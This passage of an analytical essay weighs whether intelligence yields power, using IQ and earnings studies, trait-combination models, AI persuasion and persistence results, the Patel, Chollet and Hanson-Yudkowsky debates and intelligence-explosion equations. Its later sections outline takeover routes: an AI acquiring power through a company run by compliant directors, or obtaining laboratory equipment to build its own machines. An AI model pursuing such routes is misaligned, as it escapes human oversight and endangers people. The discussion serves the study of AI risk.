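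Even if the Swedish plateau is real, it doesn't show that extra intelligence stops raising earnings. Suppose salaries rise steadily with intelligence, and then a lottery gives one person in a hundred a prize bigger than any salary. The top 1% of earners will all be lottery winners. As a group, they will be of average intelligence and score lower than the people just below them. But salaries will still rise with intelligence.

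### How an elite can hide what got people into it

Selection can hide the effect of intelligence even without a lottery. In a simple model, each of a large number of people gets two independent dice rolls, one for intelligence and one for drive. An elite profession admits everyone whose total is at least 9.

Someone who rolled a 3 for intelligence can only get in with a 6 for drive. Someone who rolled a 6 gets in with anything from 3 to 6. Within the profession, then, the cleverer people have less drive on average:

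| Intelligence | Average drive of those admitted | Average success (intelligence + 2 × drive) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 15 |

In the last column, success within the profession depends on both traits, with drive counting twice as much as intelligence. An extra point of intelligence always makes a person more successful. But anyone who studied only the members would see no relationship between intelligence and success, and might conclude that the profession is full of people who got there through drive.

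The same thing can happen among chief executives or professors, and it may be part of why people who spend their lives among very clever colleagues come to think cleverness is overrated. It is a bigger problem for claims about what separates one member of an elite from another than for the studies by Adams and colleagues and Dal Bó and colleagues, because those studies compared leaders with the whole male population.

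### Mathematically gifted children

Researchers can avoid the problem by selecting people for their ability and then waiting to see who succeeds. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth does this, and has followed very able American children for decades. Lubinski (2009) describes the question as whether differences in ability within the top 1% matter in later life, or whether there is a threshold beyond which more ability makes no difference.

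On a bell curve, the top 1% begins at an IQ of about 135. The bottom quarter of that group would have IQs between 135 and 137, and the top quarter would start at about 142. The range is narrow, but Lubinski and Benbow (2021) report that the top quarter were much more likely to earn a doctorate, publish research or literature, hold a patent or have a very high income by their mid-thirties. Even the bottom quarter did far better than the general population, in which about 1% of people hold a patent. The difference remained when researchers accounted for people's level of education and the quality of their universities. Kell (2013) reports on an even more select group of 320 people who scored in the top one in 10,000 on a university entrance test before they were 13.

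In *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, Wai and Brown (2021) review the wider research on ability and creativity and find little consistent evidence of a threshold. Studies that report one tend to be small, and they place it at different levels. Terviö mentions a similar result from Finland, where about 7% of the men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with under 1% of those below the median.

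These outcomes may favour the clever, since patents and doctorates reward the same skills that the tests measure. In *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, the study's own researchers (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010) reject the threshold but find that interests and lifestyle preferences also affect what gifted people go on to do. Across the general population, Wai and Brown put the correlation between cognitive ability and creative achievement at only 0.16.

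The gifted study and the Swedish ones can both be right. Suppose that, in a group of 100,000 men, 100 of the 1,000 most intelligent reach the top 1% of earners. The other 900 places go to the remaining 99,000 men. The most intelligent are then 11 times as likely as the others to reach the top, but 90% of the people at the top are not among them. Defenders tend to focus on the first kind of figure and critics on the second.

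All these studies cover only people, which is an extreme form of range restriction when the question is about machines. Adding chimpanzees to the sample would sharply raise the correlation between intelligence and running a company. So a modest correlation among people doesn't show that a machine far more intelligent than us would gain little from the difference. But a machine may lack virtues that nearly everyone has, such as the persistence to keep at a task for an afternoon. We can't tell from human data how much that would hurt it, and the same is true of the everyday abilities that IQ tests leave out.

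### It depends on how the traits combine

Suppose an ordinary person scores 1 each for intelligence, persistence and judgement, and a machine scores 10, 1 and 0.1. Which ranks higher depends on the rule for combining the scores, as with Fourati's measures of AGI. The last two columns of the table show what happens if engineers raise the machine's intelligence to 100 or its judgement to 0.5.

| Rule | Person | Machine | Intelligence raised to 100 | Judgement raised to 0.5 |
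| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 1 | 3.7 | 33.7 | 3.8 |
| Product | 1 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Weakest trait | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If results depend on the average of the traits, the machine is far ahead and its poor judgement hardly matters. If they depend on the product, the two are level, but enough extra intelligence can make up for a shortage of any other trait, unless that trait is entirely missing. More intelligence is useless only if the weakest trait sets the result. So a critic who says that a very intelligent machine would still be weak has to believe in something close to the last rule. Pointing out that other virtues matter isn't enough, because they matter under all three rules.

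The result can also depend on the units. If we measure judgement on a scale with numbers ten times as large, the person scores 1, 1 and 10, and the machine 10, 1 and 1. Both now have an average of 4 and a lowest score of 1. Only the product gives the same result on both scales, which is a tie.

Different tasks follow different rules. An exam with three papers follows the average. A convoy follows the weakest-trait rule, because it travels at the speed of its slowest ship. The product fits projects that must pass several stages. If an inventor needs a good idea, a working prototype and a willing investor, and has a 50% chance at each stage, she has a 12.5% chance of succeeding. A rival with chances of 99%, 50% and 5% succeeds about 2.5% of the time, despite having much better ideas.

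Modest advantages can also have a large effect when they multiply. If someone is 20% better than average in ten respects, multiplying those advantages makes them about six times as good as average overall. That might explain how people who are merely above average on each test can end up running large companies. Luck would explain it too, and it's hard to tell which is right from the Swedish data, because Adams and colleagues ranked executives by a weighted sum, which assumes that a strong trait can offset a weak one.

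How much each of a machine's traits matters also depends on who chooses the task. A machine that can pick its own projects could stick to ones that suit its strengths, much as a burglar needs to find only one unlocked window. But an opponent who sees that the machine has poor judgement will try to create situations that call for judgement, where that weakness would matter most. In accounts of AI takeover the machine usually chooses the task, while in accounts of AI failure other people or events usually determine it.

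### Can training supply the other virtues?

The critics may be right that other virtues are essential to success, but Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that charisma is also a product of the brain. On this view, people who contrast intelligence with social skill are contrasting two things that brains do, and an account of machine minds has to include both.

AISafety.info argues that even if determination or courage limits human success, the training processes that make future systems more intelligent can also increase "any other cognitive trait that matters". Evolution gave people only as much determination as helped our ancestors, and there is no reason to think that is the most a mind can have. A machine may not need some of the virtues at all. For example, people need courage to make a hundred sales calls because rejection hurts, but a program that isn't hurt by rejection can make the calls without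 courage.

This answers the claim that machines must lack the other virtues, but it assumes that "the same processes" can train them all. Developers can train a skill when they can tell quickly and easily whether the system has succeeded. For example, they can find out within minutes whether a program passes its tests. Persistence is fairly easy to train this way, because a system that gives up early doesn't finish the task. Judgement is harder, because it can take ten years to learn whether a company entered the right market, and even then people will disagree about whether the decision was wise or lucky. So even if every virtue can be trained in principle, machines will probably acquire some much later than others.

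Another objection, from a reader of AISafety.info's article, is that it is mathematically impossible to increase every trait that matters. If a trait matters then so does its opposite, and more courage means less caution. In the reader's example, investors bid up the price of any business that makes a safe and steady profit, until there is hardly any profit left for the next buyer. An owner with such thin margins can't afford to risk a loss, so this kind of business favours people with *less* courage.

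Other readers replied that a machine only has to improve on people in both courage and caution, since nobody needs the maximum of both at once. One reader pointed out that some people are more diligent, intelligent and patient than he is, and more successful as a result, so ordinary people can't be at the limit of what is possible.

Some invented numbers show how a machine could improve on both. Out of 100 business ventures, 50 would each make a million pounds and 50 would each lose a million. Three investors decide which ones to back:

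| Investor | Good ventures backed | Bad ventures backed | Profit (£ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold person | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| Cautious person | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Better-informed machine | 45 | 5 | 40 |

With the information they have, the bold investor and the cautious investor can back more good ventures only by backing more bad ones too. The machine can tell good ventures from bad ones more reliably, so it takes as many of the good opportunities as the bold investor and avoids as many of the bad ones as the cautious investor. In this case, better prediction gives the machine the benefits of both virtues. This is the strongest part of the reply, because the ability to predict is already part of the optimiser model.

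Other trade-offs have less to do with information. A negotiator who never breaks a promise gets better offers in the long run, but has to keep even the promises that turn out badly. Someone who is ready to drop a failing plan is harder for others to rely on. Better prediction helps a negotiator decide which promises to make, but doesn't let them commit to a promise and stay free to break it. A developer could run a reliable copy of a system for one job and a flexible copy for another, much as companies employ both salespeople and auditors. But the people who deal with those copies may not trust the arrangement, and trust is one of the virtues that other people have to grant.

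### What AI systems could do by 2026

Persuasion is the social virtue with the clearest results. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Specialists are a demanding comparison, and a donation is better evidence of persuasion than an answer to a questionnaire. The results count against the assumption that machines would be clever but lack charm. They don't show that a machine could keep a board's confidence through two bad years, which takes a track record as well as a good argument.

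The best available sign of persistence is the "time horizon", which METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, has estimated for many models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that it completes half the time. It was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 214 minutes for GPT-5 in 2025. In 2026 it was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, but neither makes much difference to a rise this large.

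The time horizon is only a rough guide to persistence. It measures how long the task would take a person, not how long the model keeps going, and a model can fail at a long task because it lacks knowledge rather than persistence. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard. If the risk of a fatal mistake were the same in every hour of work, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 80% of four-hour tasks but only about 10% of 40-hour tasks. Still, a critic who said in 2023 that AI models couldn't stick at anything was describing a weakness that has shrunk very quickly.

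Machines appear to do less well on judgement. In two case studies published in July 2026 as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors assessed the results and rejected them in both cases. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

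This fits the critics' view that a system can do each step and still not produce anything worthwhile. Doing research well means noticing that a result is too good to be true, or that an experiment doesn't answer the question, and no automatic test checks for that. But two cases are a very small sample. The judges had also answered the same questions themselves and may have had firm ideas about what makes a good answer. NeurIPS rejects most of the papers people submit, so rejection alone doesn't show that the agents are below human level.

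These results look more like the machine that scored 10, 1 and 0.1 than a system equally good at everything, although nobody has measured the three traits on a common scale. How much weak judgement limits such a machine depends partly on whether it has to work alone. If a person with ordinary judgement chooses the questions and throws out the bad results, the pair score 10, 1 and 1. That is better than the person working alone on both the average and the product of the scores, and equal on the weakest trait. As long as the machine needs that person's judgement, the person can also withhold it.

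## Does power come from one mind or from many that cooperate?

If a machine needs someone's approval, that person has power over it however clever the machine is. This power comes from the person's position rather than their abilities. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that most real-world power is of this kind, and that people who worry about superintelligence have overlooked it.

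### Stalin and the definition of intelligence

Patel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. Someone objected that Donald Trump would then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted that he had basically defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He could switch to a narrower definition, such as skill with abstract concepts, but the most powerful people aren't the most skilled at that. He suspects that extreme power correlates more with height than with this skill.

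The remark about height doesn't fit the Swedish military records, in which the heads of large companies stood out more for their test scores than for their height. But running a company is very different from running a superpower, and there have been too few leaders like Stalin to calculate a correlation.

The Stalin example is a strong objection to any definition that counts what a person achieves. Under Yudkowsky's definition of optimisation power, Stalin gets full credit for the Soviet state, just as the village idiot gets credit for the bank account. Legg and Hutter's measure is less vulnerable to this objection because it averages over many environments, and Stalin would have achieved much less in most of them.

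Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives him authority. Patel says games like Diplomacy and Go mislead us because their designers set out to reward strategic reasoning. He accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But companies mostly train AI systems on valuable tasks such as coding, and he doesn't think skill at those tasks brings much power. He therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", rather than one AI to outthink everyone.

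One reader replied to Patel by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence can contribute a lot to power even if charisma and appetite for risk matter too. Another reader doubted that outthinking and outcompeting are very different, since Amazon beats its rivals by thinking hard, as an organisation, about its supply chain. That is true, but such a firm still depends on suppliers, customers and courts, any of which can get in its way.

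### Do clever countries do better than clever people?

Patel supports his view by citing the economist Garett Jones, who holds that intelligence matters far more for nations than for individuals. Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. His country, which had many talented people like him, built a global empire.

Jones (2011), in *National IQ and National Productivity*, reports that 15 extra IQ points are associated with about 15% higher wages within a country, but about 150% higher productivity between countries. He suggests this is because more intelligent people tend to save more, cooperate more in repeated games and support policies that help markets work, and because they can handle delicate production processes. He calls these processes "O-ring" production, after the part that failed in the space shuttle Challenger.

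Suppose a product takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A small difference in skill then makes a large difference in output. Workers who get each step right 99% of the time will complete about 37% of their products, nearly eight times the roughly 5% completed by workers who get each step right 97% of the time.

Critics have disputed almost every part of Jones's claim. Kling, in *Great Minds and Hive Minds*, suspects a statistical artefact. He imagines sorting 1,000 people by IQ into 50 groups of 20 and comparing the groups' average incomes. If IQ and income correlate at 0.3 among individuals, the group averages will correlate at about 0.8, even though nobody has cooperated. This undermines Patel's version of the comparison, which contrasts a modest correlation for people with a strong one for nations. But it doesn't explain Jones's 15% and 150%, because sorting people into groups doesn't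 change the average gain in income per IQ point.

Other objections shrink that gap. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2015) cites American data in which income nearly quadruples between IQs of 80 and 120, a rise of about 68% for every 15 points. That is much more than Jones's figure for individuals but well short of 150%. Bet On It's *A Swarm of Thoughts on Hive Mind* adds that egalitarian norms may compress pay within a country, in which case wages would understate how much more the better workers produce.

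Wealth could also raise test scores, rather than the reverse. Jones's paper describes how lead, arsenic and poor nutrition lower children's scores, and rich countries can afford to deal with all three. Jones has presented evidence elsewhere that this effect explains little of the relationship, but the reviewer at Slate Star Codex found no such evidence in his book *Hive Mind* and called its absence the book's biggest problem.

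The data are a more serious problem. Jones relied on national IQ averages compiled by Richard Lynn. LSE (2023) reports that nobody has ever explained how samples were chosen for this dataset, and that the African samples Lynn included had lower scores than the ones he left out. In Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database*, the psychologist Rebecca Sear says the database has "absolutely no scientific merit whatsoever". Her campaign against it has led to two retractions. Jones says international maths and science tests tell a similar story, so the correlation might survive better data, but we still wouldn't know what causes it.

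Patel can make his point without national IQ, using better evidence from Jones's paper. Immigrants to the United States from different Asian countries differ in average wages by only 20–30%, a far smaller gap than between the economies they left. Migrants aren't a random sample of their countries, but the small wage gap suggests that what people can produce depends heavily on the firms, machines and laws around them. Jones and Schneider (2010), in *IQ in the Production Function*, similarly estimate that the direct effect of IQ on workers' own productivity explains only about a sixth of global inequality in (log) income.

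### Chollet and the brain in a jar

François Chollet had made a more general version of the argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He denies that a mind has an amount of intelligence independent of its situation. A brain, he says, is one piece of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes his main examples:

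- A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.
- Children who grow up without human company can no longer acquire language afterwards.
- A gifted person 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read.
- People with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable.

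Chollet concludes that our environment, not our brains, currently limits our intelligence. In his view, civilisation solves the hard problems, including building AI. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his observation that none of the billions of human brains so far has designed an intelligence. He therefore expects that a superhuman AI working alone will be no more able to build its successor than any of us would be.

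Yudkowsky, who wrote MIRI's reply, agrees that no mind works independently of its situation, but argues that some minds cope with many more situations than others, which is why people have walked on the Moon and octopuses haven't. He also thinks we can learn very little about machines from exceptional people. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, so his life doesn't show what such a brain could do.

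His best example is AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's go program. Human players built up their knowledge of go over many generations, and no individual could have reinvented it all and then beaten the masters. AlphaGo Zero did that in three days by playing against itself. A machine working alone can surpass what a civilisation has learned about a subject. But go has exact rules and a clear winner, so the program could play as many practice games as it needed. Elections can't be practised this way, so a machine trying to win one will have to rely more on what people have learned.

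Yudkowsky also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov defeated "the World", thousands of players who coordinated through an online forum, led by four chess masters. He infers that people combine inefficiently because speech passes so little information between brains. But this was only one game, and chess is the kind of contest Patel warns about. Kasparov had also studied what generations of players had discovered, so in Chollet's sense he wasn't alone either.

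Yudkowsky and Chollet disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky imagines speeding up AI researchers' brains by a factor of 1,000 without letting them do new physics or biology experiments, and suggests that progress might then be only 50 times faster. By that guess, the researchers' surroundings would cancel 95% of the benefit, as Chollet might expect, but a 50-fold speedup would still change the world.

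### Can one system pull ahead of everyone else?

Yudkowsky debated a similar question in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson. In their posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that develops tools that help it develop better tools. It keeps them to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries.

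Hanson thinks the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart came closest to doing this. In 1962, Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would improve one another, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team never became radically more productive, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

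Hanson lists conditions that affect how far a winner can pull ahead. The lead tends to be bigger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if earlier wins make later ones easier. It tends to be smaller if competitors can copy each other, share technical standards or need each other's products. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but the first farmers and industrialists gained a much smaller advantage over their rivals. Hanson attributes the smaller advantage mainly to information leaking more easily.

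Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's tools did not change the brains of the people who used them. He argues that throughout history, evolution and human brains have produced better and better designs while hardly improving as designers. An AI that could rewrite its own code would improve the designer too. Hanson objects that this theory is new and untested, whereas his own view draws on established research into innovation. *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, adds that future superintelligences will get most of their ability from vast amounts of knowledge and computing power, and much less from better architecture. One team is therefore unlikely to go from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks.

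So far, the evidence mostly favours Hanson. Language models have improved largely because companies used more data and more computing power, and the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within 9 points of each other on the coding test in the earlier table. But people still direct the research at these companies. Yudkowsky's theory has not been properly tested, because that would require a system that redesigned itself without them.

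### What made humans more powerful than chimpanzees?

Yudkowsky's standard answer to arguments like Chollet's is that they would also rule out humans. A chimpanzee is one part of a larger ecology, and its surroundings limit what it can do. Someone could have wrongly concluded from this that no ape would ever be much more powerful than a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky thinks humans became more powerful because they had better brains. Science is a powerful invention, he says, but chimpanzees couldn't use it even if someone told them to test their ideas by experiment.

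In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans dominate mainly because of culture, as each generation learns from earlier ones and adds a little. He cites experiments in which two-and-a-half-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on puzzles about space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from a demonstration. He also describes the Polar Inuit of Greenland, who lost many of their most knowledgeable members to an epidemic in the 1820s. The survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows, and they didn't reinvent them. They relearned these skills decades later from Inuit who arrived from elsewhere.

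*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes "intelligence", the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems with the help of things like technology.

Neither brains nor culture alone can explain human power. Human brains have changed little in 10,000 years while human power has grown enormously, so most of that growth must be due to culture. But chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn to read or hold a conversation, so culture needs a suitable brain. If the two multiply each other, we can't divide the result into a share from each, just as we can't divide a field's area into a share from its length and a share from its width.

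The two readings still lead to different predictions about machines. If brains matter most, a single system with a much better design could pull far ahead, even if it began with little knowledge. If culture matters most, a single brilliant system would add only a little to what it inherited. Power would grow with the number of systems, how well they learn from each other, and how many tools they can use and experiments they can run.

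The cultural reading is less reassuring than it sounds. Language models begin with a large part of what humans have written down, and they could pass on what they learn more reliably than people do. Yudkowsky points out that every new human has to start from scratch, because we can't copy and paste knowledge between brains. If Henrich is right, we should worry more about large groups of models that learn from one another than about the cleverest individual model.

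### Can one AI be a collective?

Several of Patel's readers argued that his contrast between one mind and many doesn't apply to AI. One said a single AI "is already a collective" because it can copy itself, transfer memories and share weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). Another expected the copies to share the original's aims, so the AI would need neither people nor other AIs. With enough copies, such a system might be what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence.

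Tests of AI teams partly support the idea that power comes from cooperation. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic described a team in which a lead model divided a research question among several helpers. The team beat a single model by 90% on the company's own test, but such teams used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. On a separate test of web research, the amount of text alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore come from doing more work rather than from cooperation.

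Teams do best when they can split up the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team. On financial analysis, where agents can investigate different parts of a question separately, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39–70% worse than one agent.

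Similar agents don't necessarily work well together. In *CooperBench* (2026), Khatua, Zhu and colleagues asked pairs of coding agents to add two features to the same piece of software. The pairs succeeded about 30% less often than one agent that did both jobs. The paired agents sent vague or badly timed messages, broke their commitments and misjudged what their partners were doing. Newer models may coordinate better, since developers can train this skill.

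Copies also tend to get stuck in the same place. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) that they produced about 100,000 lines of working code. But when they tried to compile the Linux operating system, they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. They made progress again once he gave them different parts of the problem.

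Adding more copies of a model doesn't remove the errors they share. Suppose half of a model's average squared error comes from a bias that every copy shares, and the other half is random. Averaging the answers of 100 copies removes nearly all of the random half but none of the bias, so the error falls only to 50.5% of its original value. With 1,000 copies, it falls to 50.05%. A group of people with different backgrounds can do better because their biases partly cancel out. An AI collective could get some of the same benefit by including different models, but its members might then not all have the same goals.

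### What copying can't supply

Even a million copies of an AI have no votes. Under current law, they also can't own a company or sign a contract in their own name. Each copy needs computer chips, which belong to someone who can switch them off. An AI can therefore become a large collective only if it has access to a lot of property or if the chips' owners agree to run it.

Copying an AI doesn't increase people's trust in it in any simple way. One reader told Patel to imagine an election in which one candidate can talk to every voter individually, which would be a huge advantage even without unusual powers of persuasion. The experiments in which AI systems outperformed professional canvassers make this more plausible. But copies of an AI share one reputation, unlike human volunteers, so a single scandal could discredit them all. Another reader answered that an AI would still face a "verification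 gap", because nobody has a good way to prove that a particular person approved what an agent did.

An AI could probably get round these limits most easily through a company. A company already has legal standing, bank accounts and contracts, and an AI that did most of its thinking could use all of them as long as human directors kept signing the documents. One of Patel's readers suggested that a superintelligence might most easily gain unchecked power through a firm. Patel's automated firms may therefore be better understood as a way for an AI to gain power than as an alternative to a powerful AI. Directors, shareholders and courts could still stop the AI, but directors who profit from its decisions may be slow to overrule them.

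Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently capable system wouldn't need human cooperation. If it could design proteins to order, it could build its own biology and then its own machines, and would no longer depend on most of the human economy. Legitimacy and property would then matter much less to it, just as conquerors have often managed without the consent of the people they conquered. But somebody has to make the first proteins in a laboratory that belongs to someone else. Until the system has its own equipment, it has to buy, borrow or steal some, or persuade people to let it use theirs.

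## Can intelligence keep growing, and does it keep paying?

A machine that has to borrow a laboratory might still gain power by becoming more intelligent. How much power it would gain depends on how fast its intelligence can grow and how much each increase helps. It could keep getting more intelligent long after the gains stopped being useful, or it could stop improving early and already be intelligent enough to do great harm.

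### How hard is the next improvement?

In Bostrom's equation, a machine's intelligence grows at a rate of D / R. D is the design effort, which he calls "optimisation power", though he doesn't mean the quantity Yudkowsky measures in bits. R is "recalcitrance", the design effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit.

If optimisation power rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence, I, growth depends on how recalcitrance changes. In every row of this table, intelligence starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% a year.

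| Recalcitrance | Growth | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls as 1/I | Hyperbolic | 2 | 10 | Infinite after 10 years |
| Constant | Exponential | 1.6 | 2.5 | 22,026 |
| Proportional to I | Linear | 1.5 | 1.9 | 11 |
| Proportional to I² | Like the square root of time | 1.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

In the last row, the difficulty grows faster than the machine's skill. The equation becomes dI/dt = 0.1/I, and its solution is I = √(1 + 0.2t), where t is time in years.

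Davis accused Bostrom of treating intelligence as potentially infinite. Intelligence has no ceiling in any of the rows, but a quantity can be unlimited and still grow too slowly to matter. In the last row, intelligence takes about five million years to rise a thousandfold.

The first row is the classic intelligence explosion. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that it depends on the generation time, which is how long a system takes to produce its successor. If every generation takes six months, there are only 20 generations in ten years, so intelligence stays finite however large each improvement is. To reach infinity in a finite time, the generations have to get shorter and shorter. If they took 12 months, then 6, then 3 and so on, they would add up to 24 months, but the tenth would have to take about 17 hours. Training runs and chip deliveries would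 presumably stop the generations from shortening long before that. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, for example if the rate of improvement is proportional to I × log(I).

### Fishing in a deep pond

Thorstad is willing to assume that general intelligence is a meaningful quantity and that machines may get close to the human level, but he objects to the growth rates. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Thorstad thinks machines would face the same problem as human researchers, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who is looking for them.

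A single slow step can also limit the speed of a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Chip factories take time to build, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Thorstad also warns against assuming that growth will stay fast just because it has been fast so far. A 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. It is now 2026, and the population is about eight billion.

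Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, which is the kind of example that supporters of the many virtues critique like.

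### One history of computer chips, two forecasts

Bostrom argues that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a machine more intelligent, could fall as the machine improves. He imagines a system whose capacity doubles every 18 months while its designers' effort stays constant, which he considers roughly in line with the history of hardware and software. The same effort then produces bigger improvements as the system grows, so recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to its capacity.

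Thorstad has two replies. The first is that the effort wasn't constant. Sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took an 18-fold increase in research effort between 1971 and 2014. The second is that doubling hardware doesn't double intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in 50 years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

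The second reply matters much more. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. If intelligence is proportional to that number, 18 times the effort produced improvements three million times as large. Recalcitrance therefore fell by a factor of about 165,000, and the first reply does not rule out Bostrom's intelligence explosion.

If intelligence is instead proportional to the number of *doublings*, it nearly tripled between an early chip with 3,500 transistors (about 12 doublings from a single transistor) and its 2014 successor (about 33). Each doubling added the same amount of intelligence but took 18 times as much effort by the end, so recalcitrance rose 18-fold. If a machine three times as capable did three times the design work, it would improve at only about a sixth of the original rate, whereas the previous scale implies an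 explosion from the same history.

Thorstad cites research on chess, go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. This favours the second scale, but the choice of performance measure matters here too. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

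### More researchers against harder problems

Growth can accelerate even if each discovery is harder than the last, as long as the number of researchers rises fast enough. Economists often describe research with an equation that Forethought applies to AI:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the easier ones are used up.

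If AI systems do the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of researchers those chips can run. Efficiency, A, then improves at a rate proportional to A^(1+λ−β), so it grows faster than exponentially whenever λ is greater than β.

If β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency is about 1.41 times as hard as the last. With λ = 1, the doubled workforce does twice as much work, so the next doubling of efficiency takes only 71% as long. With λ = 0.3, perhaps because the researchers are all waiting for the same chips, the doubled workforce does only 1.23 times as much work, so the next doubling takes 15% longer.

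Forethought notes that this is an explosion in efficiency, or in the amount of labour, rather than in intelligence. That avoids having to find a scale for intelligence, because we can measure how much computing a task takes. But we still wouldn't know whether a huge number of researchers could solve a problem that needs a better researcher.

The value of λ is disputed. The forum post *Rebooting the singularity* presents a reply to Thorstad that its author wrote with Tom Davidson of Forethought. In the comments, the author suggests that copies of Ava, a hypothetical talented researcher, might be worth more than the same number of new employees, because a company that keeps hiring eventually has to take people who are worse than Ava. A commenter replies that the copies would share all her blind spots. Carlini's 16 copies of Claude, which all got stuck on the same bug until he divided up the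 work, partly support the commenter.

The post also separates a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which it calls nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could plausibly change AI systems' abilities quickly and in ways that matter for safety. This seems right. Thorstad's arguments count heavily against growth through many orders of magnitude, but growth of one or two could already create serious problems for safety researchers.

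### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out whether AI progress can already accelerate by itself, without more human researchers or more chips. They multiply three numbers, and progress accelerates if the result is above 1:

- **The return to research.** Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this to 1.
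- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** When efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, a model gains about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much more research gets done for each extra point on the index.

The third number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% per point (nearer 17% if we compound it like interest).

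There is almost no direct evidence about the third number, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and they think this is very likely too high. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

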